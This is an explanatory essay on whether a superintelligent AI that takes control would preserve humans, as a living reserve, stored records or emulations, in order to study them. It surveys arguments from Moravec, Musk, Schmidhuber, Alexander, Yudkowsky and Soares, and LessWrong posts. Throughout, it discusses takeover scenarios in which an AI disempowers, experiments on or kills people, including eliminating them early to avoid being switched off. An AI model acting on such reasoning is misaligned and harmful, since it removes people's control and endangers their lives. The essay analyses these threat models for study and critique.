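# Would a superintelligent AI preserve humanity in order to study it?

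## What the preservation scenario is and where the idea comes from

The preservation scenario is a possible future in which a superintelligent AI controls the world and keeps human beings, or records of them, to study them. A superintelligent AI is one that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, and no such AI exists. People have speculated since at least 1863 about how machines that overtook humanity would treat it. In recent decades, some have proposed that curiosity would lead the machines to preserve humanity in some form.

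In one version, the AI catalogues the human species. It records every living language, including those with a few dozen speakers, and the songs, recipes and marriage customs that go with them. It sequences each person's genome and tracks how personalities change between childhood and old age. People also keep giving it new material to study, as they coin words, fall out with their neighbours and have children with new combinations of genes. All of that would stop if they died out, so the AI protects them by preventing wars and epidemics and setting aside land for them to live on. It uses the rest of the Earth, and everything beyond it, for its other projects. The people have food and safety, but they cannot change the arrangement.

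### What the AI wants

Saying that an AI "wants" something is shorthand for saying that it reliably acts to bring that thing about, whether or not it has feelings. Philosophers and AI researchers distinguish terminal goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it wants because they help with another goal. Someone who learns Korean for love of the language has a terminal goal, while a diplomat who learns it for a posting in Seoul has an instrumental one.

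Either a terminal or an instrumental goal could lead an AI to study people. It might want knowledge about humans for its own sake. Or it might want something unrelated, such as safety from other civilisations it could meet in space, and study humans because they are the only civilisation within reach. An instrumental interest lasts only until the AI has learned what it needs or found a more efficient way to learn it. A terminal interest has no such built-in end, but whether it would lead the AI to preserve humans depends on exactly what the AI is interested in, since it could want facts about humans without wanting humans to exist.

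The AI in the preservation scenario is usually misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its makers or humanity would endorse, though it need not be hostile. An AI that shared humanity's goals would protect people whether or not it wanted to study them. The research motive matters most when the AI is misaligned, because such an AI would have few other reasons to leave anyone alive.

### Three forms of preservation

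A **living reserve** is a human population that continues to reproduce, so humanity does not go extinct. It could hold billions of people or a few thousand. The AI might talk to them every day or watch them without ever revealing itself.

A **stored record** consists only of information, such as genomes, brain scans, texts and recordings, with no one left alive. It differs from plain extinction only in that an AI with complete genomes and enough biological skill could in principle raise new people later. A stored record would satisfy a good deal of an AI's curiosity about humans, so that curiosity might not lead it to keep anyone alive.

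An **emulation** is a running computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. Philosophers have not settled whether an emulation would also have experiences. If it would, it could be well or badly off, and an AI that kept emulations would be keeping people of a kind. Otherwise, the AI would be keeping only very elaborate records.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described one route to such a copy. Electronic parts gradually replace a person's failing brain until no biological part remains, and the personality has become a pattern that can move between machines. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) also estimated how much storage simulated people would need. He allowed less than 10¹⁵ bits for a brain and about 10¹⁸ bits for a person with a body and immediate surroundings, which makes 10²⁴ bits for a city of a million.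 The solar system has about 10⁵⁶ atoms, so if every hundred atoms stored one bit, there would be room for 10³⁰ such cities. These are rough guesses, and storing a mind takes fewer resources than running one. But they explain why Moravec thought a superintelligence would need only a tiny fraction of its resources to simulate people.

The forms can also overlap or follow one another. An AI might maintain a reserve for a century, decide it had learned enough, and then keep only the recordings.

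Being preserved for study is different from being kept as a pet. Pet owners want company or amusement, so they train and breed animals to be pleasant. A researcher wants information, and an animal trained to please makes a poor specimen. An AI that kept people in a reserve to study them would have some reason to leave their customs and quarrels alone, which a pet owner would not have. It would also have a reason to leave their diseases untreated, or to run experiments that no fond owner would allow.

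The scenario also differs from rule by an AI that cares about human welfare for its own sake. The two could look identical for long periods, because healthy people who live ordinary lives may well supply the best data. The two AIs would act differently when welfare and knowledge conflict. Suppose an epidemic in one isolated valley would teach the AI something it could not learn any other way. An AI that cared about the people in the valley would stop the epidemic, while an AI that cared only about knowledge would have to work out whether it could do without them as research subjects.

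### Tegmark's twelve outcomes

The best-known catalogue of futures with advanced AI is in *Life 3.0* (2017), by the physicist Max Tegmark. Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarised its twelve outcomes for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that Tegmark helped to found, and the institute invited readers to say what future they would want. A summary of the book by the consultancy Innovation Vista groups the outcomes as follows:

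- Humans and a superintelligence coexist in "libertarian utopia", "benevolent dictator", "protector god", "zookeeper" and "enslaved god". In the last of these, humans confine the AI and use it.
- Nobody builds a superintelligence, or nobody builds a second one, in "gatekeeper", "egalitarian utopia", "1984" and "reversion".
- Humanity dies out in "conquerors", "descendants" and "self-destruction".

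In three of the coexistence outcomes, an AI is in charge of a surviving human population, which makes them natural comparisons for the preservation scenario. The table compares them with a living reserve. Its entries for Tegmark's outcomes are based on Conn's descriptions.

| Outcome | Who holds power | Why the AI keeps humans | How people live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent dictator | The AI, openly | For their own good, as most of them see it | Under strict rules that most people welcome |
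| Protector god | The AI, in hiding | To maximise their happiness | With a feeling of control; many doubt that the AI exists |
| Zookeeper | The AI, which is all-powerful | Left open | Like zoo animals, lamenting their fate |
| Preservation scenario (living reserve) | The AI, openly or in hiding | To study them | However the research requires |

In every row, the AI holds power that people could not take back, but its motive differs. "Zookeeper" comes closest to the preservation scenario. A research interest would fit it well, but so would amusement or sentiment, because Conn describes how the captives feel and not why the AI keeps them. Innovation Vista lists the zookeeper among the friendly AIs that coexist with humans by choice. The AI does choose the arrangement, but "friendly" is an odd description of it because the captives lament their fate.

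The preservation scenario specifies the AI's motive but not how it would treat people, so from the inside it could look like any of the other three. If people lived in a reserve without knowing they were being watched, their lives would resemble life under the protector god. If the AI announced itself and kept good order, people might take it for a benevolent dictator. If it kept only a stored record of humanity, the outcome for people would be the same as in "conquerors", in which the AI gets rid of them because it regards them as a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources.

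### Where the idea comes from

The oldest part of the idea is a comparison between humans and domestic animals. The English writer Samuel Butler made it in *Darwin Among the Machines*, an article published in the *Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, on 13 June 1863. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a book chapter on early ideas about machine evolution, Butler saw that machines had developed much faster than animals or plants and concluded that humans were creating their own successors. Man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". In a passage reprinted in Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)*, Butler expected people to be better off under this arrangement, because humans on the whole treat their own animals kindly. His examples included cattle and sheep, which people kill for food, so the comparison is somewhat less reassuring than he intended.

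The first generation of AI researchers made the comparison again. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, interviewed Marvin Minsky of MIT for *Life* magazine. Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. He said that once computers had control, humans might never get it back and would survive only as long as the computers allowed it: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, told Liversidge (1987), in *Profile of Claude Shannon*, that he could picture people one day being to robots as dogs are to humans. He also said that he was "rooting for machines", but he was answering a different question, about whether strong chess computers depressed him.

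The important early source for curiosity as the motive is Moravec, who came to it in stages. Butler had reasoned from kindness to livestock and Minsky from luck, while Shannon gave no reason. In a passage of Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec*, the human race has been "swept away" by its artificial offspring. Four years later, in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, he supposed that the minds of the far future would occasionally think about the human past, as people occasionally think about bacteria. A powerful enough mind could remember a person in such detail that the person would be alive again inside the memory. He argued that if such minds spent even a minute fraction of their effort on this, they would replay the whole of human history many times, with variations.

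Moravec stated the motive outright in an interview with the science writer Charles Platt for *Wired* magazine. *Superhumanism* (Platt, 1995) reports his forecast that robots would spread through space, convert the material there into machinery, and eventually want the Earth too. Humanity would not last long after that, though Moravec expected the end to be quick and painless. He nonetheless thought the machines would find humans interesting. "We are their past," he said, comparing their interest to that of people today in the origins of life on Earth. He predicted that the machines would be able to reconstruct human civilisation down to the atom by tracing physical events backwards in time, and that preserving people this way would take few of their resources.

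In this early and unusually clear statement of the idea, Moravec predicts that the AI's interest in people would outlast the people themselves. He did not regard that as a loss, since he saw the robots as humanity's children and as more likely than biological children to bring the dead back. Readers who do not share his view of what counts as survival will see the forecast differently. The forecast also rests on two large assumptions. The first is that past events can be recovered in atomic detail from the present state of the world. Nobody knows how to do this, or whether it is possible. The second is that machines would keep many human priorities, which Moravec expected because they would develop from human programming, as a child grows from its parents' DNA. Platt granted that this had some logic to it, but thought that Moravec held it almost as an article of faith. A misaligned AI would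 lack these priorities, at least in part.

In 2012, contributors to LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and the risks of AI, debated several arguments that AIs will need humans, including one that AIs will need them as objects of study. The idea reached a much larger public in 2023, when Elon Musk founded xAI and said that an AI built to understand the universe would find humanity too interesting to destroy. Supporters and critics were still disputing that claim in 2025 and 2026.

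### Four questions

Whether the idea offers any real hope depends on four separate questions. Humanity would survive as a living population that runs its own affairs only if all four had favourable answers.

A superintelligence might not want to study humans at all. Human scholars find other cultures fascinating, but an AI need not share that interest. Even an AI that needed knowledge about people to achieve some other goal might quickly learn all it needed.

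Moravec thought a superintelligent AI would not need living people in order to study humanity. If records or emulations could answer everything the AI wished to know, its curiosity would give it a reason to preserve them, but not to keep people alive.

Whether a superintelligence would maintain a reserve for humans depends on the opportunity cost, which is what it would give up by not putting the same resources to their best alternative use. Even if the reserve took up only a tiny share of what the AI controls, the AI could decline to maintain it if it preferred to use that land and energy for something else.

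Preserved people might still lack self-determination, the ability to decide, individually and together, how they live and what they become. An AI could leave a reserve almost entirely alone, so that its members held elections, made discoveries and raised their children without interruption for centuries. They would still live under what political philosophers call domination, because the AI could interfere at will, even if it never did.

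## Theoretical arguments that a superintelligence would want to study humans

People who think a superintelligence would study humans usually make one of two arguments. Some expect the AI to be curious, which would make knowledge one of its terminal goals. Others argue that knowledge of humans would be an instrumental goal even for an AI without curiosity, such as one that wanted only to make as many paperclips as possible. The weak point of the first argument is that nobody knows how to make an AI curious in a way that is good for people. The weak point of the second is that, although any capable AI would probably need knowledge, that need may have little to do with humans.

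### Musk's argument from curiosity

Elon Musk made the best-known argument from curiosity in July 2023, in an online talk about his new AI company, xAI. He said that the safest AI would be as curious and truth-seeking as possible, because it would find humanity more interesting than anything it could have in humanity's place. Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.*, quotes him as saying that all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system combined are probably "not as interesting as humanity". Musk preferred this plan to programming an AI with a moral code, because someone would have to choose whose morality to use.

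He gave a fuller version in February 2026, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, interviewed him for Collison's podcast, Cheeky Pint. His reasoning has five steps:

1. People will not stay in control of an AI that is vastly more intelligent than they are, so their future depends on what it values.
2. xAI's mission is to understand the universe. An AI with that goal must be curious and must go on existing, so it will want the universe to contain more intelligence, and more kinds of it.
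3. One of the things a curious AI would want to know is where humanity is heading, and it can see that only if humanity continues.
4. Getting rid of people would gain the AI very little, perhaps a tiny increase in the number of its robots or solar cells, all of them copies of ones it already had.
5. It would lose the information tied to humanity, including everything it could have learned by watching humanity develop. The trade is a bad one, so the AI would keep people.

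Musk called these probabilities and not certainties, and he accepted that an AI might fail to keep to its mission.

Steps 4 and 5 are the most persuasive part of the argument. Musk needs people only to be worth more to the AI than the few machines that would replace them, not to be the best possible use of all the matter in the solar system. But the comparison favours people only because he assumes that the extra machines would be identical. Patel suggested that the AI could make a million varieties of robot. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI, made the same point in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, asking why an AI that cares about variety would not make its AIs different from each other. Humanity would then have to be more interesting than the most interesting thing the AI could build from the same atoms, which is much harder than being more interesting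 than rocks.

Mowshowitz also pointed out that Musk conflates two goals an AI might have, understanding the universe and watching interesting things happen. An AI that wants understanding could most easily answer the question of where humanity is going if humanity were extinct, because there would be nothing left to predict. Only an AI that wants to watch interesting things happen has a reason to preserve humanity, and even then Musk would have to show that leaving people alone is more interesting than interfering with them.

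Step 2 also has a gap. Patel observed that understanding the universe, spreading intelligence and spreading humans are three separate aims, and that people who try to understand the universe do not try to increase the number of chimpanzees. He added that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union made real discoveries while serving terrible governments. Musk replied that scientists trapped in such a system will do their physics inside it. This seems to concede Patel's point that a mind can be scrupulous about the truth in physics and have no particular concern for people.

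### Schmidhuber's theory of curiosity

Musk never defines "interesting", and much depends on what it means. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Switzerland, has worked for decades on a definition precise enough to program. In *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with the consultancy BCG, he described curious agents as ones that invent their own experiments to get data from which they can learn something new about how the world works.

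To turn this into mathematics, Schmidhuber measures learning by compression. Someone who finds a pattern in a set of data can write the data down more briefly. A list of the dates of every full moon in a century fills several pages, but a reader who knows the interval between full moons can replace most of it with one date and a rule. In Schmidhuber's theory, the agent's reward for learning is the number of bits that the new pattern saves:

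reward = C(old model, h) − C(new model, h)

Here h is everything the agent has observed so far, and C is the number of bits it needs to store h with a given model, including the bits that describe the model. The agent chooses the actions it expects to bring the largest rewards. A subject is interesting to the agent only while it is getting better at compressing that subject.

A small example with made-up numbers shows the effect. An agent watches three screens, each of which displays 1,000 binary digits.

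| What the screen shows | Bits needed before learning | Bits needed after learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random digits | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 010101…, a pattern the agent already knows | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Random digits, each shown twice (00111100…) | 1,000 | 520 | 480 |

The random screen has no pattern, so the agent cannot improve, and it has nothing left to find on the 0101 screen. On the screen with doubled digits, the agent notices the doubling and from then on stores one digit from each pair, which takes 500 bits, plus 20 bits for the rule. If that screen then shows another 1,000 digits, the agent can store them in 500 bits straight away, so it earns no reward, even though it still cannot predict half of them. Under the theory, pure noise and fully understood things are both boring because the agent cannot learn to store them in fewer bits.

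People in a reserve would keep producing new material, but Schmidhuber's formula doesn't reward newness in itself. An AI that had worked out how languages change and how genes combine might find that the remaining material differed every day but offered nothing more to learn. How soon that would happen depends on how many patterns human life contains and how hard they are to find, both of which are unknown.

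Schmidhuber himself expects the interest to pass. In a 2017 interview with The Hindu, *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us*, he said that AIs would be "super interested in us" and in their own origins as long as they did not understand life and civilisation, but that in the long run they would be much more interested in other AIs. He explained to BCG that most beings pay attention to those like themselves, such as politicians to other politicians and frogs to other frogs, because they can work with them or must compete against them.

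The claim about frogs does not follow from the formula. Potential partners and rivals matter because they can help or hurt, whereas the formula rewards an agent for learning from anything at all. An AI might even learn less from another AI of the same design than from a human, because it already knows how the other AI works. In Schmidhuber's own forecast, people survive because the AIs leave, not because the AIs are curious about them. He told The Hindu that the AIs would move into space, where there is a billion times more sunlight than on Earth, and would then have very little to do with humans. He does not expect anyone to exterminate humans deliberately, although he granted that humans have wiped out many species by accident.

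### What a curious AI might do with people

An AI could find people interesting indefinitely and still treat them badly. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, argued this in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), published three days after Musk's talk. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, he wrote, and this "rarely ends well for the fruit flies". A curious AI might decide that suffering is more interesting than happiness. It might find both interesting, and make half of humanity flourish while the other half suffered as a control group. Or it might keep people in tanks and prod them to see what happened.

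Alexander also doubted that an AI interested in human flourishing would stay interested. Scientists have occasionally built colonies of very happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen, and once they knew, they went back to other experiments, such as measuring how long rats will struggle before they drown. He suggested that after a thousand years of studying contented humans, an AI might prefer to study intelligent lizard-people.

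A superintelligence that studied humans might not be interested in what people consider richest about themselves, such as their cultures. If the least predictable thing about humans were how their fingerprints form, and their cooking followed from a few facts about taste receptors, Alexander's curious AI might grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed everyone nutrient sludge. The example is a joke, but it fits Schmidhuber's formula quite well, because the formula measures how much an agent can learn from something, which is not how humans set their own priorities.

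Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the objection further in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. They write that an AI driven towards interesting things would almost certainly find something more interesting to do with human matter and energy. For example, it could build other minds and study those. If something very like a human did turn out to be the most fascinating thing possible, they expect the result to be horrible. Mowshowitz gives a reason to think so: an AI that wanted people to be as interesting as possible would remake them for that purpose, and they would be unlikely to enjoy it.

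The claim that humans are almost never the most interesting option rests on the number of alternatives. Evolution did not select human minds for how instructive they would be to an AI, and enormously many other minds are possible, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the existing ones were the most interesting. The argument is strong for an AI that picks the single most interesting arrangement of matter and makes as much of it as it can. It is weaker for an AI that loses interest in each subject in turn, because humans would only need to be one of the many subjects it studies. Humans also have the small advantage of already existing, whereas the AI would have to design and build the alternatives.

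### Training an AI to be curious

The arguments so far depend on the AI being curious. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a superintelligence would be curious by default. Human chess players need dedication and a will to win, but chess programs beat them without either. Similarly, a superintelligence could test hypotheses and learn about the world because its plans required it, without feeling anything like fascination. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, developers who want a curious AI will have to train it to be curious.

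Alexander explained why that is difficult. Developers shape an AI's behaviour by reinforcement learning, which means rewarding some actions and penalising others. Suppose xAI rewarded an AI every time it did something that looked curious. The AI might go on to find lost Mayan cities in Guatemala and send probes to the moons of Neptune, and pass every test of curiosity that anyone set. But many different goals would produce the same behaviour during training, and they would come apart once the AI was powerful. He gave three examples:

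- The AI might want to know the position and nature of every atom in the solar system. The surest way to achieve that is to empty the solar system, after which there is nothing left to be wrong about.
- It might be curious about things that exist and indifferent to things that do not exist yet. It could then forbid people to have children, who would only complicate its picture of the world.
- It might value complexity in the sense used in information theory, where random noise is more complex than a human being. It could then replace people with noise.

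Schmidhuber's formula avoids the third problem because noise earns no reward, but it is still open to the more general concern that most formal definitions of curiosity are best satisfied by something people would find very dull. For compression progress, that might be a machine that generates an endless series of puzzles, each slightly harder than the last. An AI that got its rewards from such a machine would have no reason to study human history.

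*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, another page of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, describes an incident at Musk's own company, xAI. The company instructed its chatbot, Grok, not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. The incident shows a developer asking for truthfulness and getting something else, but it involved a written instruction to a chatbot and cannot show what a superintelligence would want. Yudkowsky and Soares add that succeeding in making an AI value truth would be no better, because happy, healthy and free humans are not an efficient means of producing truths.

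Musk has argued that moral training is risky because an AI that learns what goodness is could flip and pursue the opposite. Alexander found little evidence that this happens. He added that if it did, a curious AI could flip too, and come to prefer dull moon rocks to people. He would rather have an AI that follows orders, because its owner could tell it to be as curious as possible. If it began to dissect people, the owner could tell it to stop, whereas an AI that was curious from the start would have no reason to obey.

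### Studying humans to predict aliens

If AIs needed to study humans for practical reasons, nobody would have to work out how to give them the right kind of curiosity. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for making advanced AI safe, reports an argument by Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom that some behaviours help with almost any goal. An AI will make more paperclips, or prove more theorems, if it survives and gathers resources. The arguments in this group try to show that studying humans is another such behaviour.

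In the 2012 LessWrong discussion *Wanted: "The AIs will need humans" arguments*, which Kaj Sotala started to gather material for this survey, one commenter argued that AIs would need to study people to learn what aliens might be like. An AI that wants to turn as much matter as possible into gold, for example, would spread through space, where it might meet aliens or AIs built by aliens. These could be the greatest threat to its plans, so it would want to know what they are likely to be like. Its best clue would be its own origin on Earth, the only case it knows of in which a species evolved, formed a civilisation and built a superintelligence. It would therefore preserve the history of that case and run simulations of it. The commenter thought that this argument applied to a broad range of superintelligences, but not to all of them, or even to 99 per cent of those that people are likely to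 build.

Others in the thread accepted the motive but disputed what would follow from it. One noted that the AI would have no reason to give its simulated people long or pleasant lives, and that many of those lives would be short and hard if it copied history faithfully. Another thought that a single generation of humans would provide more than enough data. The original commenter estimated that the study would stay useful for billions of years, because the threat was so serious and human history so rich. A critic replied that even an inexhaustible subject is worth studying only if the AI has no better use for the resources, and listed sources of evidence that would take fewer resources. The AI could study other AIs, which would exist anyway and could be more diverse than humans. It could also design new life forms to test particular hypotheses, or raise a few humans under controlled conditions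 and experiment on them.

The defence was that history cannot be replaced once it is lost, and that no sensible AI would casually throw away clues about a mortal danger. That is a good reason to keep records of the past, but a much weaker reason to keep a population going. The AI would want to understand how a species comes to build a superintelligence, but that has already happened by the time it takes an interest, and people living under its supervision afterwards would not be repeating it. Humanity is also only one case, so even close study of it would teach the AI little about how much civilisations differ, which is what it most needs to know before it meets a strange one. The commenter conceded that human history would matter less after the first encounter with advanced aliens, and did not claim great confidence in the overall argument.

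Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that keeps records of humanity and sells a copy to a distant alien civilisation, which then runs digital humans for its own purposes. They call this the most plausible story they know in which people go on living after a superintelligence takes over, but they do not consider it a happy one.

Another contributor to the 2012 thread relayed a different argument, from an interview with the novelist Vernor Vinge, who popularised the idea of a technological singularity. AIs might keep humanity as a backup, because humans would eventually build new machines if a disaster destroyed all the existing ones. This would at least require living people. But a superintelligence could presumably make a backup that worked faster than waiting for a second industrial civilisation and was more likely to restore the same AI with the same goals.

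### Keeping options open

An AI can have a reason to spare humans before it knows what use they are. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021), written in the hope that a future AI will read it, argues that killing everyone is irreversible, while an AI that spares humanity can change its mind later. *An appeal to AI superintelligence* (Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2023) makes the same case in an open letter to the AI. It argues that the AI will learn much more than it knows now, and that some of what it learns may give it a reason to want people around. The AI might be able to bring humans back, but that could take more resources than keeping them alive.

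Economists call this kind of benefit option value, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that humans will prove to be worth 10,000 units of whatever it values. That chance is worth 100 units, so if keeping people means giving up 50 units, the AI should keep them. If it later learns more and lowers its estimate to 0.1 per cent, the option is worth only 10 units, and the AI should give it up.

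A reader of the open letter made this objection in the voice of an AI that cares only about making squiggles. The AI would probably keep humans in some form while it was unsure, because keeping them would take few resources. But it would settle on the best strategy as soon as it was powerful enough to work one out, so its uncertainty would not protect them for long. Under the option argument, then, an AI has the most reason to preserve humans at the start, when it knows least. That is also when people are most able to switch it off or build a rival, which gives it the strongest reasons to get rid of them. Turchin acknowledges that fear of being switched off could lead an AI to kill people. He replies that the AI could reduce the risk from humans to almost nothing without killing them, which seems plausible for an AI far more capable than they are.

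An AI could also keep this option without keeping a free and healthy population. Miller and colleagues ask an AI that is determined to kill everyone to first make sure it could bring them back, which would preserve most of its options. Another reader worried that such appeals might replace the risk of extinction with a risk of suffering, since none of them gives an AI a reason to make the lives of the people it keeps worth living.

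### Humanity as a source of complexity

The LessWrong post *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* makes the most ambitious of the practical arguments, though it describes itself as speculative and invites criticism. Like Schmidhuber, it treats learning as compression, but as a means to other ends. Finding more of the world's patterns gives an agent more accurate beliefs, which help it get more of whatever it wants. To find new patterns, the agent needs complex data from outside itself. Simulations can't supply this, because they only work out the consequences of rules the AI already has. The post argues that the right kind of complexity is scarce, since most of the universe is empty space, gas and stars, and that human civilisation and the rest of life on Earth are its largest known source, so an AI that destroyed them would destroy its own training data.

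The post applies this to a paperclip-making AI that may one day meet a rival intent on making screwdrivers. Any pattern in human civilisation might help the AI in that contest, even if the chance is small. The AI would also have a reason to leave people alone, because interference would spoil the data. It might leave for space, avoid building anything near the Earth, and watch from a distance, and people might never learn that it had escaped. The post cites the environmental movement, the protection of Nicobar islanders from outside contact, and the sterilising of Mars probes as evidence that advanced civilisations move towards non-interference.

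A critic asked how likely it was that a flourishing and largely undisturbed human society would be the best source of novelty a superhuman intellect could devise. The critic suggested that it might do better with humans forced to work in "creativity salt mines", a more obedient engineered species, or a chaotic machine with no living things in it. The reply was that interference contaminates the data, much as a language model gets worse when it is trained on the output of other language models. This answers the suggestion of forced labour, but not the chaotic machine or the possibility that the AI could set up new species on other planets and then leave them alone.

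The premise about simulations is also too strong. In the 1990s, as Schmidhuber mentioned to The Hindu, a neural network at IBM taught itself backgammon by playing against itself. Everything it learned was implicit in the rules, but it still became a better player. Much of mathematics also consists of working out the consequences of known rules. An AI does need outside data to learn which rules the outside world follows, because it can't learn that from a simulation. The case for studying humans therefore depends on whether human life follows rules that matter to the AI's goals and that it could not discover anywhere else. An AI built to make paperclips would probably gain little from studying the marriage customs of a mountain village, however complex they are.

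Andrew Revkin, an environmental journalist, proposed a broader version. He argued that AI needs energy and information, and that a living planet will always contain more information than a dead one because living things and evolution keep generating it. He hoped that people could use this argument to persuade a superintelligence to conserve the biosphere, including humans. When he tried the idea on Google's chatbot, Gemini, it listed several weaknesses. One of them is a real difficulty, though a chatbot's answers are no guide to what a superintelligence would want. Evolution takes thousands of years to produce anything new, and an AI that thinks in nanoseconds might prefer to generate its own novelty.

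Revkin himself noted another difficulty. Extinction also produces biological novelty, because the disappearance of some species makes room for others, so an AI that valued new forms of life might welcome an occasional catastrophe. His argument also supports preserving the biosphere more than it supports preserving people. Humans clear forests and drive other species to extinction, and an AI that wanted as much biological information as possible might conclude that the Earth would hold more of it with far fewer people.

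### Diminishing returns

Both kinds of argument face a problem that contributors raised in the 2012 thread. The more an AI has learned about a subject, the less it gains from further study. It will continue only while the next period of study is worth more than the best other use of its resources.

A toy calculation with invented numbers shows what this implies. Suppose that the first century of studying a human reserve is worth 1,000 units to the AI, and that each later century is worth half as much as the one before. The same land and energy would yield 10 units per century in their best alternative use. The seventh century of study is worth about 16 units and the eighth about 8, so the AI stops after seven centuries. By then it has gained more than 99 per cent of the value it could ever have gained from the study. The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions.

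| Value of each century of study | Study ends if the alternative is worth 10 units | Study ends if the alternative is worth 1 unit |
|---|---|---|
| Starts at 1,000 and halves every century | After 7 centuries | After 10 centuries |
| 1,000 divided by the number of the century (1,000, 500, 333…) | After 100 centuries | After 1,000 centuries |
| Starts at 1,000 and halves every century, but never falls below 5 | After 7 centuries | Never |

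When interest fades quickly, it makes little difference how much the AI gives up to keep the reserve. Cutting the value of the alternative tenfold preserves humanity for only three more centuries. Giving up less helps a great deal if interest fades slowly, and it can protect people permanently if they keep producing something of lasting value to the AI. Even then, that value has to exceed the value of the alternative. In the bottom row, the AI could gain 5 units from people every century forever, and it still gets rid of them if it can gain 10 some other way.

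The number of working horses in Britain peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell below two million by 1924 as engines took over their work, according to the economic historian Gregory Clark, whom Sotala and Yampolskiy cite. All of the horses could have stayed in work at some wage, but that wage no longer paid for their feed. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that an AI that gains from trading with humans might gain more by replacing them with better trading partners. An AI that studies humans could likewise decide to replace them with better research subjects.

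The calculation holds the value of the alternative fixed, which may be unfair to Musk, because other subjects have diminishing returns too. An AI that wanted only knowledge, and had already built every telescope and particle accelerator from which it could learn much, might learn less from building one more than from watching people for another century. The value of its alternative would then have fallen to 1 unit or below. But the paperclip maker values the trillionth paperclip as much as the first, so the value of its alternative stays the same while its reasons for studying humans weaken with everything it learns. Diminishing returns therefore weaken the practical arguments more than the argument from curiosity, although the practical arguments were supposed to work for any kind of AI.

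## Whether study would require living people

An AI that wanted to study humanity could in principle record nearly everything measurable about the people alive today. After that, it would need living people only to learn what they did next, and perhaps not even for that if it could simulate them convincingly. The case for keeping anyone alive for study therefore depends on how much the AI could learn from future human lives that it couldn't learn from simulations.

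### What a catalogue would contain

A complete catalogue of human diversity would include everyone's genome and a map of everyone's brain. It would also cover the world's 7,000 or so languages, with enough recorded speech to show how people use them, and practices such as how people graft fruit trees, settle debts and bury their dead. Many of these practices have never been written down, and a film of a woman grafting a tree wouldn't show why she chose that branch. To capture the range of human personalities, the AI would have to follow people for years, because a single questionnaire can't show how someone changes after a divorce or a war.

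These parts overlap, because a fluent speaker's brain must somehow contain the language. But nobody can yet read a language or a memory from images of a brain, so a cataloguer using present methods would need the recordings too.

### How much storage it would take

A person inherits about 3.1 billion letters of DNA from each parent, or 6.2 billion in all. Each letter is one of four, so it takes 2 bits to store, and a person's genome takes 12.4 billion bits, or 1.55 gigabytes. Storing the genomes of all 8.3 billion people would take about 13 billion gigabytes. *Whole-genome sequencing of 490,640 UK Biobank participants* (Carss, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest present catalogues, which covers only about 0.006 per cent of the people alive.

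Brain images take up far more space. Shapson-Coe (2024) and colleagues imaged a cubic millimetre of human cortex, which a surgeon had removed during an operation for epilepsy, in enough detail to show individual synapses, the connections between neurons. The sample contained about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses. Scaling it up to a whole brain takes three steps:

1. The cubic millimetre produced 1.4 petabytes of images. A petabyte is a million gigabytes.
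2. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, put the volume of a human brain at 1,000 to 1,400 cubic centimetres. The middle of that range is 1.2 million cubic millimetres.
3. Multiplying 1.4 petabytes by 1.2 million gives about 1.7 million petabytes, or 1.7 zettabytes.

Other methods give similar figures. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes 2 petabytes of data collected from 0.93 cubic millimetres of mouse brain. At that rate, a human brain would need 2.6 zettabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate from the image resolution instead. If each point in the image is 10 nanometres wide, a cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ points, and at two bytes per point a whole human brain takes 2 to 2.8 zettabytes. If each point is 25 nanometres wide, it takes 0.13 to 0.18 zettabytes.

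The table is based on 2 zettabytes per brain, 1,000 hours of speech per language at 32 kilobytes per second, and 80 years of continuous video of every person at one megabyte per second.

| Part of the catalogue | One record | Number of records | Total in bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded speech | 115 gigabytes | 7,000 languages | 8 × 10¹⁴ |
| Genomes | 1.55 gigabytes | 8.3 billion people | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ |
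| Lifelong video | 2.5 petabytes | 8.3 billion people | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Brain images | 2 zettabytes | 8.3 billion people | 1.7 × 10³¹ |

The speech recordings for every language on Earth would take up less storage than the images of that single cubic millimetre of cortex. A superintelligence could still store the brain images easily if it could fit one bit in every hundred atoms, as Moravec supposed. In silicon, the whole catalogue would then weigh about 600,000 tonnes, roughly the cargo of two large oil tankers. Moravec's assumption is reasonable, since DNA already stores a bit in about thirty atoms.

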